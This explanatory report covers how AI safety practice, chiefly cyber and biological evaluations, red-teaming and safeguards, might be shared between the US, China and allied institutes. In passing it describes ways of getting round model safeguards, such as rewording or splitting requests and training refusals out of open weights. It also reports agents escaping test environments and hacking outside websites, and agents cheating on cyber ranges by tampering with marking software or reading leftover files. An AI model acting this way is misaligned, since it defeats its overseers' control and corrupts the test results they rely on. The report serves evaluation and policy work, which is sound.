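# Sharing technical safety practice across AI labs and national ecosystems: what can be transferred, and what cannot

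## Cyber and biological safety work, and who does it

Companies that build advanced AI models, and a few government institutes, test those models for the ability to help with cyber attacks and biological weapons. They also attack the models' safeguards to find weak points, and guard the models against theft and misuse. Each of these activities is a safety practice, meaning a repeatable way of testing, attacking or protecting a model, including the skill needed to carry it out. An ecosystem is the developers, institutes, regulators and contractors of one country or bloc, together with the laws they work under.

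On 10 November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in New York that Washington and Beijing expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He was due to travel to Shenzhen a week later for a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi. Either side could email the other a written description of a test, but running the test may also require a simulated computer network and someone who can tell whether a low score means a weak model or a badly run test.

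In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution commentary, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) suggest that an exchange might include testing protocols, methods for attacking a model before release, ways of training a model to do what its users intend, and techniques for keeping a model inside a safe environment. They would confine the talks to a few technical risks, starting with cyber attacks and biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Other lists start with similar risks. *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the agency's explainer in The Straits Times, gives infrastructure hacking and bioweapons as dangers that both countries recognise.

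The American side may have less ready to share than Bessent's phrase suggests. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the most capable models in August 2026. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), it had still not published the framework in September.

### One model from training to release

The American company Anthropic moved its model Claude Mythos from the lab to users in an unusually public way, and the process shows where each kind of work comes in.

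A model's weights are the very large set of numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it.

Developers run dangerous-capability evaluations once a model works, and often during training, to test how well it performs tasks that could cause large-scale harm, which here means cyber attacks and biological weapons work. For cyber, a tester might give the model flawed software and see whether it finds and exploits the flaw. A harder version puts the model in a cyber range, a simulated network where it attempts a multi-step attack without touching real systems. Testers can't test biological weapons work this directly, because no one will let a model's user make a pathogen to see if it can be done. They instead use sets of expert questions, or uplift studies, which compare how well people do a harmless but related task with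 and without the model's help.

The score depends heavily on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, computing budget and tuning that testers use to bring out the model's best performance. A careless tester can make a dangerous model look harmless. Marking can also introduce errors, especially for agents, which are models that carry out a task in many steps by themselves. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on evaluations, told the Associated Press in November 2026 that older methods check only an agent's final result, such as whether it booked the right flight, and so miss serious mistakes along the way (La Nación, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*). Sharing test questions is therefore of little use without also sharing the elicitation and marking methods.

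Anthropic decided not to release Mythos to the public because the model had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities. The company announced the finding and the decision on 7 April 2026, according to MacCarthy and Schonander.

A developer that does want to release such a model needs safeguards against misuse, such as refusals trained into the model, filters on its inputs and outputs, and checks on who the user is. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards that block sensitive questions about cybersecurity and biology.

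Safeguards also need testing. Red-teaming is an authorised attempt to make a model or its safeguards fail, in order to find weaknesses before others do. It differs from evaluation, though people often confuse the two. Evaluators of Mythos test whether the model can break into a network. Red-teamers working on Fable 5 test whether a stranger can get it to help with a break-in even though Anthropic has told it not to, perhaps by rewording the request or splitting it into innocent-looking pieces. Good red-teaming produces a collection of working attacks rather than the measurement a good evaluation provides, and malicious people could use those attacks until the developer fixes the weaknesses.

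Meanwhile, the developer has to keep the weights from being stolen, because a thief who runs the model on his own machines can avoid the filters and user checks. The developer also has to contain its agents, since some have recently escaped from training or testing environments. OpenAI acknowledged in 2026 that its agents had hacked into outside websites, including an Australian government data portal. Some of the relevant practice is already public, so engineers in Beijing can read it without any dialogue between governments. For example, NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has announced a set of key practices for incident readiness during training and evaluation.

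The last kind of work is deciding who may use the model. Anthropic gave access to Mythos through Project Glasswing, which helps organisations harden their own systems and by July had grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries. None was Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, turned down a Chinese think tank that asked for access. On 12 June, three days after the release of Fable 5, the US government sent Anthropic an export control order that limited foreign access to both models, and Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 altogether. The government later lifted the controls on Fable 5. In mid-July, when MacCarthy and Schonander were writing, it still restricted the more capable Mythos 5 to approved users in the United States.

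### Open and closed weights

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 because the weights had never left its control. Users of a closed model reach it through a service that the developer runs or supervises, with filters between the user and the model. If a red team finds a hole, the developer can patch it for every user the next day. It can also cut off a customer who keeps asking about nerve agents.

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and the developer no longer controls how they are used. Many writers, including MacCarthy and Schonander, call such models open-source, though developers often keep the training data and code private. Four days after the export order on Fable 5, the Chinese company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model. An order to Z.ai could not now recall the copies people have downloaded.

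Whether a model's weights are published determines who can apply a safeguard. Anyone who downloads the weights also gets the trained refusals, but a user with modest skill can train them away. Filters and user checks work only if whoever runs the copy installs them, and a person who wants the model for an attack will not. The developer therefore has to act before publication, by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, testing the model harder, or withholding the weights. MacCarthy and Schonander call the security of open models an unsolved technical problem, and for that reason they think it a good subject for joint work.

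Open-weight models are, however, easier for outsiders to evaluate. Anyone with enough computing power can test one, and the US government's testing centre has assessed GLM-5.2. Outsiders need the developer's permission to test a closed model beyond what ordinary customers see.

This matters a good deal for what the two countries could exchange, because China's models are almost all open, according to MacCarthy and Schonander. If Anthropic gave a Chinese developer the full design of the filters on Fable 5, the developer could put them on its own hosted service, but they wouldn't affect copies of its model running elsewhere. American developers also publish weights, and the US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encourages them to, so the US has the same problem, though it is greater in China.

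### The companies, the institutes and the evaluators

The large American developers do most of the testing and nearly all of the safeguarding of their own models. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry non-profit for safety work, has six members, which its *Membership* page lists as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. To join, a firm has to show that it can build or deploy frontier models and that it has a record of safety work. The FMF's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) lists separate workstreams on biology, cyber and security. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body modelled on the self-regulator that oversees American brokers. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*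 cites unnamed people as saying that the body would have no government oversight and might start by early 2027.

The US government's AI testing centre is part of NIST, in the Commerce Department. It was recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), using President Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence". Most of its published work carries its old name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its remit is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, such as those involving cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It works with the Defense and Energy Departments and the intelligence agencies on methods and tests. Google DeepMind,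 Microsoft and xAI have signed agreements that let the centre test their models before and after release, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

The centre is small for such a remit. The Associated Press reported in November that it gets $10 million a year and has no permanent director. Two former officials told the AP that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. By August, Congress was asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular systems performed. The centre still publishes guidance, such as the document on incident readiness, but a foreign institute would most want to compare test results with its own.

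Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), has about eight times the budget. AISI is a government body that tests models from the leading developers, often before release, and publishes research on how to test them. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in 2025.

Both belong to a network of such institutes that dates from 2024. The network has also changed its name, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government announced the new name and the UK's role as coordinator in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. AISI (2026) lists ten members, not including China: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

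Independent evaluators work alongside the institutes. METR, a non-profit in California, is best known for measuring the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, based on how many hours a skilled person would need. Irregular, a security company, builds cyber tests and has run them on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Both depend on the goodwill of the developers whose closed models they examine, since those developers can limit their access or forgo the evaluation.

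Chinese developers include Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed research institute, both trains models and studies their risks. In 2025 it published a framework for managing frontier model risks with Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety and reports on Chinese safety work in English. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, develops tests and benchmarks, and a national standards committee known as TC260 drafts the security standards for generative AI. In February 2025 China presented the China AI Safety and Development Association, an association of existing bodies, as its counterpart to the foreign safety institutes. An American official looking for the Chinese equivalent of CAISI would therefore have several organisations to approach.

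### Competitors, allies and rivals

Whether a practice can transfer from one of these organisations to another depends partly on the practice and partly on the relationship between the two organisations.

OpenAI and Google are competitors, and antitrust law limits what they may agree between themselves. But they operate under the same law, so a court can enforce a contract between them, and the same government centre can test both companies' models. Members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) have had an agreement since March 2025 to tell one another about certain flaws and threats, according to the forum's *Information Sharing* page. Going further has proved difficult. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* that Anthropic and OpenAI came close, earlier in 2026, to an arrangement for stress-testing each other's public models, but did not conclude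 it.

Allied states such as the United States and Britain have separate laws and secrets, but they have long shared some of those secrets. Their institutes can compare methods in detail, and in December 2025 the American centre hosted the network's members in San Diego to discuss automated evaluations. Even so, NIST (2026) said in its account of that work that the centre would continue to advocate for US interests. An alliance also does not guarantee access to a model. If only approved users in the United States may use Mythos 5, a hospital in Manchester is excluded, as is one in Shanghai. Allies do not always sign the same documents either. In November 2026, Canada, France and four other states joined ten companies in a "Paris call" that commits the companies to some independent testing. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* noted that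 the United States and China did not join.

The United States and China are rivals, and no court has authority over both, so each has to assume that the other will use what it learns for its own advantage, including in an attack. CAISI's remit reflects this rivalry, since it includes assessing adversaries' systems and looking for backdoors in them, alongside work with American industry. The American office best qualified to talk to Chinese evaluators about testing is therefore also responsible for inspecting Chinese models for hidden threats.

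Another difficulty for anyone in Bessent's position is that governments conduct the dialogue, but companies own much of the practice. The Treasury Secretary can offer NIST's guidance without asking anybody. But Anthropic owns the filters on Fable 5 and the attacks its red team has tried on them, and it cooperates with the government's testers voluntarily.

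## What it means to transfer a safety practice

A state institute in Beijing could hold every document on Anthropic's cyber testing and still be unable to run the tests itself.

A safety practice has transferred when the recipient can carry it out, gets trustworthy results, and acts on them, all without the giver's help.

Running a test takes money, computers and staff as well as instructions. An institute with three engineers and a small computing budget can't run a test that needs days of machine time for each model, however clear the instructions are.

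Trustworthy results are harder to achieve, because a score doesn't show whether the test was run well. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes a trial in which testers from Britain, Australia and the European Union's AI Office gave two open models the same published hacking tasks, starting from the same settings. In 13 to 40% of the tasks they failed, the models had run into faults in the simulated machines. The tasks could still be solved another way, but a tester who looked only at the scores might have attributed every failure to the model's lack of ability. In a separate strand, on fraud and leaks of private information, the testers used two other models as markers, which disagreed with human markers in about 23% and 28% of cases and were too lenient in most languages.

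Outsiders also have to be able to trust the results. If a Chinese institute reports that a Chinese model can't break into a network, an American official will want to know how hard the institute tried to get the model to do it. Chinese officials have the same reason to doubt American results.

Finally, somebody has to act on a bad result. The testers often can't do so themselves. The US government's testing centre, for instance, has only voluntary agreements with developers. With an open-weight model, the result also has to arrive before the model is published. Action matters because governments and companies share safety practice to lower risk, and a test that never changes a decision doesn't do that. A developer who learns a method perfectly but ignores its findings has acquired the skill without lowering the risk.

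### Disclosure, coordination and collaboration

Disclosure passes on information, which is often useful even when no practice is transferred. The United States and China plan a channel for rapid warnings about serious AI incidents, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A warning that an agent had escaped from a test would help the other government protect its networks, but it would not teach that country's developers how to contain their own agents.

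*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) distinguishes two forms of cooperation. In coordination, the parties acknowledge shared views or agree on common goals, which each then pursues independently. The paper's example is the Seoul Ministerial Statement on AI, which ministers from 27 countries and the European Union signed. In collaboration, the parties do the work jointly, as the American and British AI safety institutes did when they tested a model.

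Transfer may follow from a shared statement or from joint work, but it doesn't have to. States can sign the same statement without learning anything from one another. Partners learn more from joint work, though what each one learns depends on which tasks it does. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the fraud and leaks strand, Singapore ran the main tests and sent the other institutes guides for marking the results. An institute that translated the tasks and marked the answers got practice in those two jobs. France and South Korea also ran variations of the test themselves, which is better evidence that they could run such tests without Singapore.

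A practice can also transfer without any cooperation. For example, an engineer in Shanghai might download a foreign institute's testing software, learn to use it well and persuade her employer to delay a dangerous release. This would meet all three conditions, even if the institute never heard of it.

### What a practice is made of

Most safety practices involve a written procedure, software, test content, and results, which are files that anyone who has them can copy. They also involve elicitation know-how, skilled people, and access to a model, which depend on experience or on the position of whoever holds them.

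Software is the easiest part of a safety practice to share. Britain's AISI publishes a testing platform called Inspect, and Singapore has published one called Moonshot. According to NIST, members of the international network of AI safety institutes tried the same model on both platforms in the network's first pilot test, and recorded their methods so they could discuss how the differences affected the results.

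Test content, the tasks themselves, is just as easy to copy but often needs work before it is useful. Seah and colleagues drew most of their tasks from public collections, some of which were written for chatbots. They had to turn "how can I do this" questions into instructions to do it, then write simulated tools for the agent to use. Translators had to decide which parts of a tool's code should be in Korean or Kiswahili. Content also loses value as it spreads, because test questions can end up in a model's training data and raise its score without changing what it can do.

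Results describe one model in one set-up, so they don't give the recipient anything to run. But an institute that repeats a test on the same model and gets roughly the published score has some reason to think it set the test up properly.

Only part of elicitation can be written down. A tester can pass on prompts, tools and settings, but in the joint exercise the best settings varied between models. Raising the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, made one model less accurate and hardly affected the other. Doubling the limit on how much text an agent could read and write, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (words or pieces of words), produced almost no extra successes. UK AISI warned that with more capable models or different tests, too low a limit could make the model look weaker than it is. Because copied settings may not suit a new model, the recipient also needs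 people who can find the right ones and notice when a score looks wrong.

Those people get their skill by running tests. An institute can hire or borrow them from elsewhere, or train its own staff over months of joint work.

Skill cannot replace access to a closed model. The developer can grant that access, and its own government may be able to press for it, but a foreign institute can only request it.

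### Four risks of working with a rival

Just because part of a safety practice can be copied doesn't mean its owner should share it. Bucknall and colleagues name four risks for a state that works on AI safety with a rival.

The work might make the world's most capable models more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, is a safety technique that also improved performance. The work might instead help the rival in particular, narrowing a lead that the other side wants to keep. It might expose sensitive information, because researchers may need to know where a country's networks are weak to judge what an AI attacker could do to them. Lastly, it might give a partner a chance to do harm, such as by hiding a backdoor in software that both sides use.

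The paper then rates four areas of work against these risks.

| Area | Advances the global frontier | Advances the rival | Exposes other sensitive information | Gives an opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
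| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Verification here means checking a claim, for instance about how much computing power went into training a model. It scores well because the parties can agree in advance on what to check. Bucknall and colleagues compare it with the Open Skies Treaty, which lets countries fly over each other's territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. The remaining risks come from the checks themselves. An inspector in a data centre may see how its owner protects it, and a partner who helps design the checks may build in a way to cheat. Developing the tools in the open and rewarding anyone who finds a flaw would make cheating harder.

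Protocols are agreed procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident or an outline of what a company's safety framework should contain. The paper gives them the lowest rating in every column because they codify what both sides already know and writing them doesn't involve handling an AI system. States and companies have sometimes skewed international standards to favor their own industries, but the paper treats this as an exception.

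Infrastructure built for safety research can also be used for harm. A computing cluster that two states build together could train a dangerous model, and either state could tamper with the cluster. The paper makes an exception for general testing platforms such as Inspect and Moonshot, on the grounds that they probably reveal nothing sensitive.

The main worry about sharing evaluations is elicitation, because a method that brings out a model's best performance in a test can do the same in ordinary use. For example, testers found the instruction to "think step by step" valuable, and developers later built it into some of their products. A good test of a dangerous ability also lets a developer who wants that ability measure progress towards it. Tests for cyber and biological weapons work draw on specialist knowledge that governments guard, unlike tests for false or biased statements.

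RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) similarly suggests that it may be safer to avoid technical matters and keep to risk management protocols and incident reporting.

These ratings, such as "minimal" and "moderate", are judgements rather than measurements, and Bucknall and colleagues call them preliminary. They also date from a year before Anthropic withheld Mythos because of the vulnerabilities it had found, and a method for getting the most out of a model in a cyber test is probably more sensitive now.

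A larger gap, which the paper acknowledges, is that it doesn't weigh benefits. This matters most for protocols. A protocol that only codifies common knowledge is safe to share because it teaches the recipient little. It may still be useful, since two governments that define an incident the same way can understand each other's warnings. But a state that shared only what the paper rates as minimal risk could spend years in dialogue without transferring much practice.

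The categories are also broad. "Evaluations" covers both a test for biased answers and a test for help with nerve agents. Even a single evaluation includes some parts that are harmless to share and others that are not, so a negotiator needs a rating for each part.

### Dividing up a simulated network attack

AISI's cyber range The Last Ones shows how this might work. An agent has to steal data from a protected database inside a simulated company network. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the attack's 32 steps into nine milestones for scoring. Each model gets five separate runs of up to 100 million tokens and a standard set of hacking tools.

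The ratings below cover the four risks of one state giving each part of such a test to a rival. Bucknall and colleagues rated only whole areas, so these ratings are this report's own rough judgements.

| Part | Advances the global frontier | Advances the rival | Exposes other sensitive information | Gives an opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written procedure | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Software that runs the agent and the network | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
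| The network, its planted flaws and the solution | Low | Medium | Low if invented, high if copied from a real network | Medium |
| Scores | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Full transcripts of the runs | Low | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Elicitation know-how | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Skilled staff on loan | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| Access to a closed model without its filters | Low | High | Low | High |

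The procedure is rated low throughout, and much of it is already public. The software gets one medium rating because a rival's code could contain backdoors, though the recipient can inspect open code before running it.

The network itself is a harder case. Its owner can copy it in an afternoon, but a developer could train an agent on it until the agent was good at breaking into networks of that kind, and the range would then no longer work as a test of that agent. But keeping the network secret is less useful than it once was. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) argues that the lack of an open set of ranges was holding back evaluation, and releases one that a Chinese institute could start practising on.

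Results need to be split into scores and full transcripts. A score shows a rival roughly how capable a model is. A full transcript contains every command the model tried, including those that worked, and a developer could train a model on a large collection of them.

Most of the high ratings are for things a recipient needs to get trustworthy results. Elicitation know-how would help the recipient test its models properly, but also use them in attacks. A tester on loan brings that know-how and whatever else she has learned at work, which for a government employee may include flaws in real networks. A rival given access to a closed model without its filters could use the model directly or copy its abilities by training on its outputs.

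A giver could therefore hand over the procedure, the software, the scores and perhaps an invented network it no longer needs for its own tests. The recipient would then have to develop its own elicitation. To check how good that elicitation was, both sides could test the same open-weight model on the same range and compare scores. Matching scores would give each side some evidence of the other's competence, without either having to explain its methods or open up a closed model.

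The check has limits. A team can get the most out of a weak model and still fail with a strong one. The runs on The Last Ones may use 40 times as many tokens as the starting limit in the joint exercise, and an agent working that long can go wrong in ways a short test never reveals. A state might also hold back its best methods during the comparison to hide how good it is.

### Locks on nuclear weapons

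States have previously faced the problem of making a rival's dangerous technology safer. In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), an article on nuclear safety and security technology, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied how the United States dealt with it.

A permissive action link is a lock that prevents anyone without the right code from setting off a nuclear weapon. The United States developed such locks around 1960 and shared the basic design with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. An unauthorised Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. Bucknall and colleagues, who draw on Ding's article, add that early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing secrets about the weapons.

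By the definition of transfer, this was a favourable case, because the Soviet Union already had nearly everything it needed except the idea, which disclosure could supply. Soviet engineers could build a lock once they had the idea, and building it themselves meant they didn't have to trust American hardware. Soviet leaders had their own reasons to want control over their weapons, so they needed little persuasion to use it. The Soviet Union did later fit its own locks, although it is hard to establish how much it owed to the American example.

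In the 1990s, however, the United States decided against sharing its lock technology with China. After 2001 it helped Pakistan guard its arsenal but again withheld the locks. Ding argues that newer locks were more complex and more closely tied to the design of the warhead, so a general description was no longer much help. Useful assistance would have required long technical exchanges, in which American experts risked revealing how their own weapons worked. Such exchanges also depend on trust between the two sides' experts, which takes years to build. American and Russian weapons laboratories built that trust after the Cold War and worked together on the safety and security of warheads.

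Complexity can't be the whole explanation. Washington's relations with Beijing, Islamabad and Moscow also differed in many other ways, and a handful of cases with the same giver is too few to separate the effect of the technology from that of politics. Pakistani officials feared that American devices might contain a backdoor for disabling their weapons, which would have been a reasonable fear even with a simple lock.

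China did learn from the United States in other parts of the nuclear field. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, credits collaboration with helping China develop a modern regulatory system for nuclear power and improve the security of its nuclear materials. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) also disputes the common American view that China's weapons programme succeeded mainly through theft. Hecker took part in this history and clearly thinks it was worthwhile, so his account is not neutral. But regulation and material security are closer to protocols than to warhead design, so their success fits Ding's explanation.

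Hecker's history also shows how information leaks through the informal parts of a friendly exchange. In 1979 Harold Agnew, then director of Los Alamos, had dinner in Washington with a Chinese physicist without knowing that his companion had led the experimental work on China's bomb. Agnew later became the first Westerner to visit the Chinese nuclear test site at Lop Nur. With his hosts' permission, he took some rock cores and gave them to colleagues at Los Alamos, who wanted to know how the ground at the test site carried the shock of an explosion.

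Ding's explanation applies to AI with one change. A complicated lock was hard to share partly because it was a physical object inside a secret weapon. A cyber range is also complicated, but it is software that a recipient can download and have running within days. The difficulty in AI is that people need experience to use the software well, and they need access to models. A simple idea, such as reading the transcripts of failed runs before trusting a score, can pass between rivals as easily as the idea of a coded lock did.

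The comparison is also weaker because a lock gives a government more control over a bomb without making the bomb more powerful, whereas better elicitation makes a model more capable for whoever uses it. RAND draws on the same history to argue that the United States may again want to keep its competitors safer in its own interest, but warns that it must avoid advancing Chinese AI while doing so.

RAND also concludes from the case that earlier contact between experts can be critical to later cooperation. Such contact can outlast official engagement. China and the United States opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing ten years ago, and their rivalry has since derailed official engagement on the subject. A Chinese state body still runs the centre, and experts from both countries met there in July 2026, according to NTI (2026), an American non-profit that helped host the talks.

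AI testers may need that kind of contact more than weapons engineers did, because their methods go out of date so fast. The idea of a coded lock was just as useful ten years after the Americans explained it. An institute that learned to test the models of 2025 and then lost touch with other testers could get misleadingly low scores from the models of 2026, with no obvious sign of a problem.

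## Cyber evaluations: tools, test ranges and joint tests

Testers measure how dangerous a model would be as a hacker by giving it systems to break into and recording how far it gets. An exchange between Washington and Beijing could well start with these tests. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the White House's August framework as a way to test the hacking capabilities of advanced American models.

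### Puzzles, exploits and ranges

A tester first chooses what the model has to attack. The simplest choice is a capture-the-flag puzzle, which human hackers also solve in competitions. The puzzle's designer plants a flaw in a program or a machine and hides a short piece of text, the flag, behind it. A model that submits the right text has solved the puzzle, so software can mark the answer without human judgement. UK AISI rates the difficulty of its puzzles from non-expert to expert. According to its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, no model could complete an expert puzzle before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time.

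In an exploit-writing benchmark, the tester gives the model a vulnerability and asks for a working attack, so the model doesn't have to find the flaw itself. ExploitBench, which appears in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), is one example.

Both sorts of task test skills mostly in isolation, while a real attacker has to combine them. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* reports that models often do well at writing code or analysing a network, but fail when they have to do one after the other or recover from their own mistakes. Irregular concludes that single-task tests underestimate the risk. Missing a model's failure to combine skills would more naturally lead testers to overestimate the risk, but they misjudge it in either case.

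A cyber range tests whether an agent can combine different skills in a single attack. In The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, the agent has to map the network, exploit flaws, steal passwords and other credentials, move from machine to machine and reverse-engineer unfamiliar software before it can reach the database. AISI estimates that the whole attack would take a human 20 hours.

### Tools, budget and attempts

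A language model only produces text, so the tester connects it to software that runs its commands and returns the output. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* describes the agent on The Last Ones as a standard type that reasons, acts, reads the result and repeats. The agent works from Kali Linux, an operating system with hacking tools preinstalled. A long attack produces more text than a model can take in at once, so the software condenses the earlier part of the run to let the agent continue.

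Poor tools can greatly increase the number of tokens a test uses while barely changing the score. In the 2025 joint exercise on agents, Seah and colleagues removed the agents' tool for running Python programs but left Python on the machine. The agents usually worked around this, for example by starting Python from the command line, and their success rates fell only slightly. But on Intercode, a public set of 79 puzzles, one model used about 13 times as many tokens as before and the other about 120 times as many. An institute with poor tools and a low token limit might have run out of tokens and reported that the models were weak.

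The tester then sets the token budget. AISI allows up to 2.5 million tokens for each attempt at its easier puzzles, 50 million for the harder ones and 100 million for The Last Ones, so ten full runs of The Last Ones could use a billion tokens. Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached the limit, so its April score is a lower bound on its ability. AISI ran two older models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, only up to 10 million tokens.

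Repeated attempts matter because an agent's results vary from one attempt to the next. Seah and colleagues found that, for about half of the Intercode puzzles, a given model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of finishing The Last Ones. An institute that ran the test once would see no complete attack seven times out of ten, and an institute that ran it five times would still see none about one time in six.

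Each attempt also needs a fresh copy of the network. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes one model using progress that another model had already made on a target. If the range is not reset between attempts, evaluators could credit a model with a break-in it did not carry out.

### Scores and transcripts

The same runs can be scored in several ways. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones. It finished in three of its ten attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A tester who counted only complete attacks would have given Opus 4.6 zero, the same as a model that never got past the first machine. Grouping the steps into milestones gives partial credit without rewarding every small action.

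In May a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the attack in six of ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. With only ten attempts each, two equally good models would differ by three or more completions roughly a quarter of the time by chance. The improvement is easier to believe because the newer version also completed AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial control systems.

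The April version had failed on Cooling Tower, but AISI warned that this was little evidence about the model's ability to attack industrial controls. The model had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, which a score of zero alone would not have shown.

Testers therefore read the transcripts, partly to look for cheating. An agent can obtain a flag without carrying out the intended attack, for example by finding a published solution online, reading a file the range's builders left behind, or tampering with the marking software. Transcripts also reveal faults in the test. Seah and colleagues looked for such faults and for bad habits in the agents. They had too much text to read, so they used keyword searches and a second model to pick out passages. They caution that such a scan misses some problems and reports others that aren't there.

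Preventing cheating can cause faults in a test. Cutting the test machine off from the internet stops an agent from looking up the answer, but some puzzles need a download. On one Intercode puzzle, both models failed all ten attempts. In the case Seah and colleagues traced, the agent couldn't fetch a file that the testers could open in a browser.

Even a successful run on The Last Ones leaves much unknown, because the network has no defenders or defensive software and the agent isn't penalised for setting off alarms. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but couldn't tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one. RAND argues that tests should include active defenders, and AISI plans ranges that do.

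Test ranges with live defenders will be harder to transfer. An institute that copied one would have to reproduce the defenders' behaviour as well as the machines. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher on evaluations, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that each step from testing a model to testing a system, and then to testing several agents together, adds sources of variation.

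### The parts that already travel

Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot are open-source testing platforms. They help joint work mainly by providing a common record of what happened in a test. Inspect represents a run in standard units, such as messages and tool calls, whichever company made the model, so an analyst in Canberra can follow a run from London without first learning the software used there. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2025) reported that review was faster in its second exercise than in its first because participants agreed on Inspect and on prompts at the start.

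Public benchmarks can be shared just as easily. The American centre did not take part in the network's third exercise, but the testers used its version of Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level puzzles, because the centre had put the code online. Singapore published the test prompts from the second exercise through Moonshot, and an engineer in Beijing can download both the prompts and the Cybench code.

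Anyone who copies a benchmark also copies its mistakes. The instructions for one Intercode puzzle refer the agent to a file called "encrypt.txt", but the file is actually named "encrypt.py". In a case that Seah and colleagues examined, this error caused four out of ten attempts to fail. Others who use the benchmark may count such failures as evidence that their model is weak.

Formats for reporting results are less settled. The institutes have learned to record the exact version of the model and the test, the temperature, the limits on output, the prompts and the marking method. Seah and colleagues also want every report to give the number of attempts and the margin of error. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* presents a scoring scheme for whole attacks as an extension of Irregular's scheme for single tasks. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*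 (2026) reports that the network completed its first best practice document in July 2026, around the time of a meeting in Seoul where AISI showed a new Engineering Playbook for evaluations.

Published reports still leave out information that a newcomer needs. Nobody can check a new set-up against the third exercise's cyber scores, for example, because the report identifies the two models only as "Model E" and "Model F". The report's detailed analysis also says that a higher temperature hurt Model E's performance, but its summary of key findings says this happened to Model F. A participant could email to ask which is correct, but a reader outside the network has to guess from the charts.

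### The same test with different results

The network has published three joint exercises. In each, the institutes aimed to learn how to test and treated the models' scores as secondary.

| | Late 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the tests | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Singapore for languages, with separate runs by Australia and Japan; United Kingdom for cyber | Singapore for fraud and leaks, with variations by France and South Korea; United Kingdom, Australia and EU AI Office for cyber |
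| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B for languages; Mistral Large for cyber | Two unnamed models for fraud and leaks; two unnamed open models for cyber |
| Tasks | School mathematics, reading comprehension, a multilingual test | Harmful requests and attempts to get round safeguards; Cybench and a private French cyber benchmark | Agent tasks on fraud and leaks; Cybench and Intercode |
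| Languages | 14 in the multilingual test | Ten, with Japanese and Korean translations for cyber | Nine for fraud and leaks |

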